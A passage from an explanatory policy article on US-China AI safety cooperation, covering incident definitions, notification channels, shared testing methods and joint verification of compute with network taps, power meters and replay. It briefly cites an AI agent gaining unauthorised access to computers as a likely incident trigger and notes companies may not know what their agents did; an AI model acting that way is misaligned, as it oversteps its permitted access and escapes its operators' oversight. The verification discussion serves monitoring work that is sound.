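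Scholars have already done some preparatory work. Since 2019, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security, and each has published three reports on AI terms, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026).

The governments could test a definition on past events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in a VOA article on the incident channel, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet Triolo's test, but perhaps not Chan's. If American and Chinese officials disagreed about that case, they would discover this before a real emergency.

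Governments need more than a definition of an incident before they can notify each other. Triolo points out that each first needs a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents, and then technical staff who can judge them. A company may not know what its AI agents have done, so the victim's government should also be able to ask questions through the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

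The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A company or government can hide an AI agent's actions more easily than a nuclear explosion could have been hidden, and a state could also call a deliberate cyberattack an accident. A notice would be more believable if the sender included a hash of its logs and agreed to show part of them later under managed access.

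China might still say nothing after a major AI incident. Schaefer expects it to close itself off, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States might be just as reluctant to disclose an incident if it involved a military system.

Political disputes can also close a channel when the two sides need it most. The United States and China have discussed accidents at sea under an agreement signed in 1998. China suspended those talks in August 2022, after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024 (UA.News, *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*). If the efficiency of AI methods triples each year, it would rise about sixfold during a break of that length. Technical staff could keep a basic channel open if both governments agreed in advance that the alerts would continue when the wider dialogue was suspended.

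Bessent has described exchanging testing methods more clearly than any other step. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, also argues that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The two sides could explain how they set up a test, how many attempts they allow and what they count as success, while keeping the questions secret.

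The two sides could also test the same open-weight model separately and compare the results. Because the model is already public, using it would not reveal either side's secrets. If one side found a dangerous ability that the other had missed, both would learn that passing the other side's tests was weaker evidence of safety than they had thought. They should not share the details of tests for biological weapons abilities, because a good test can also contain dangerous instructions.

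Joint work on verification tools requires somewhat more trust, but it has a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each invited the other's scientists to measure a test on its territory. The two countries then agreed on rules for verification, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

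American and Chinese engineers could do something similar with network taps, power meters and replay. They could start with a small cluster running a published model, so that neither side would risk revealing its best methods. H200s would be convenient because the United States already lets China buy them and Amodo is building its pilot on them. Each side would try to cheat while the other tried to catch it. They would need to agree beforehand to report every weakness they found, because a side that kept one secret could later use it to violate a real treaty.
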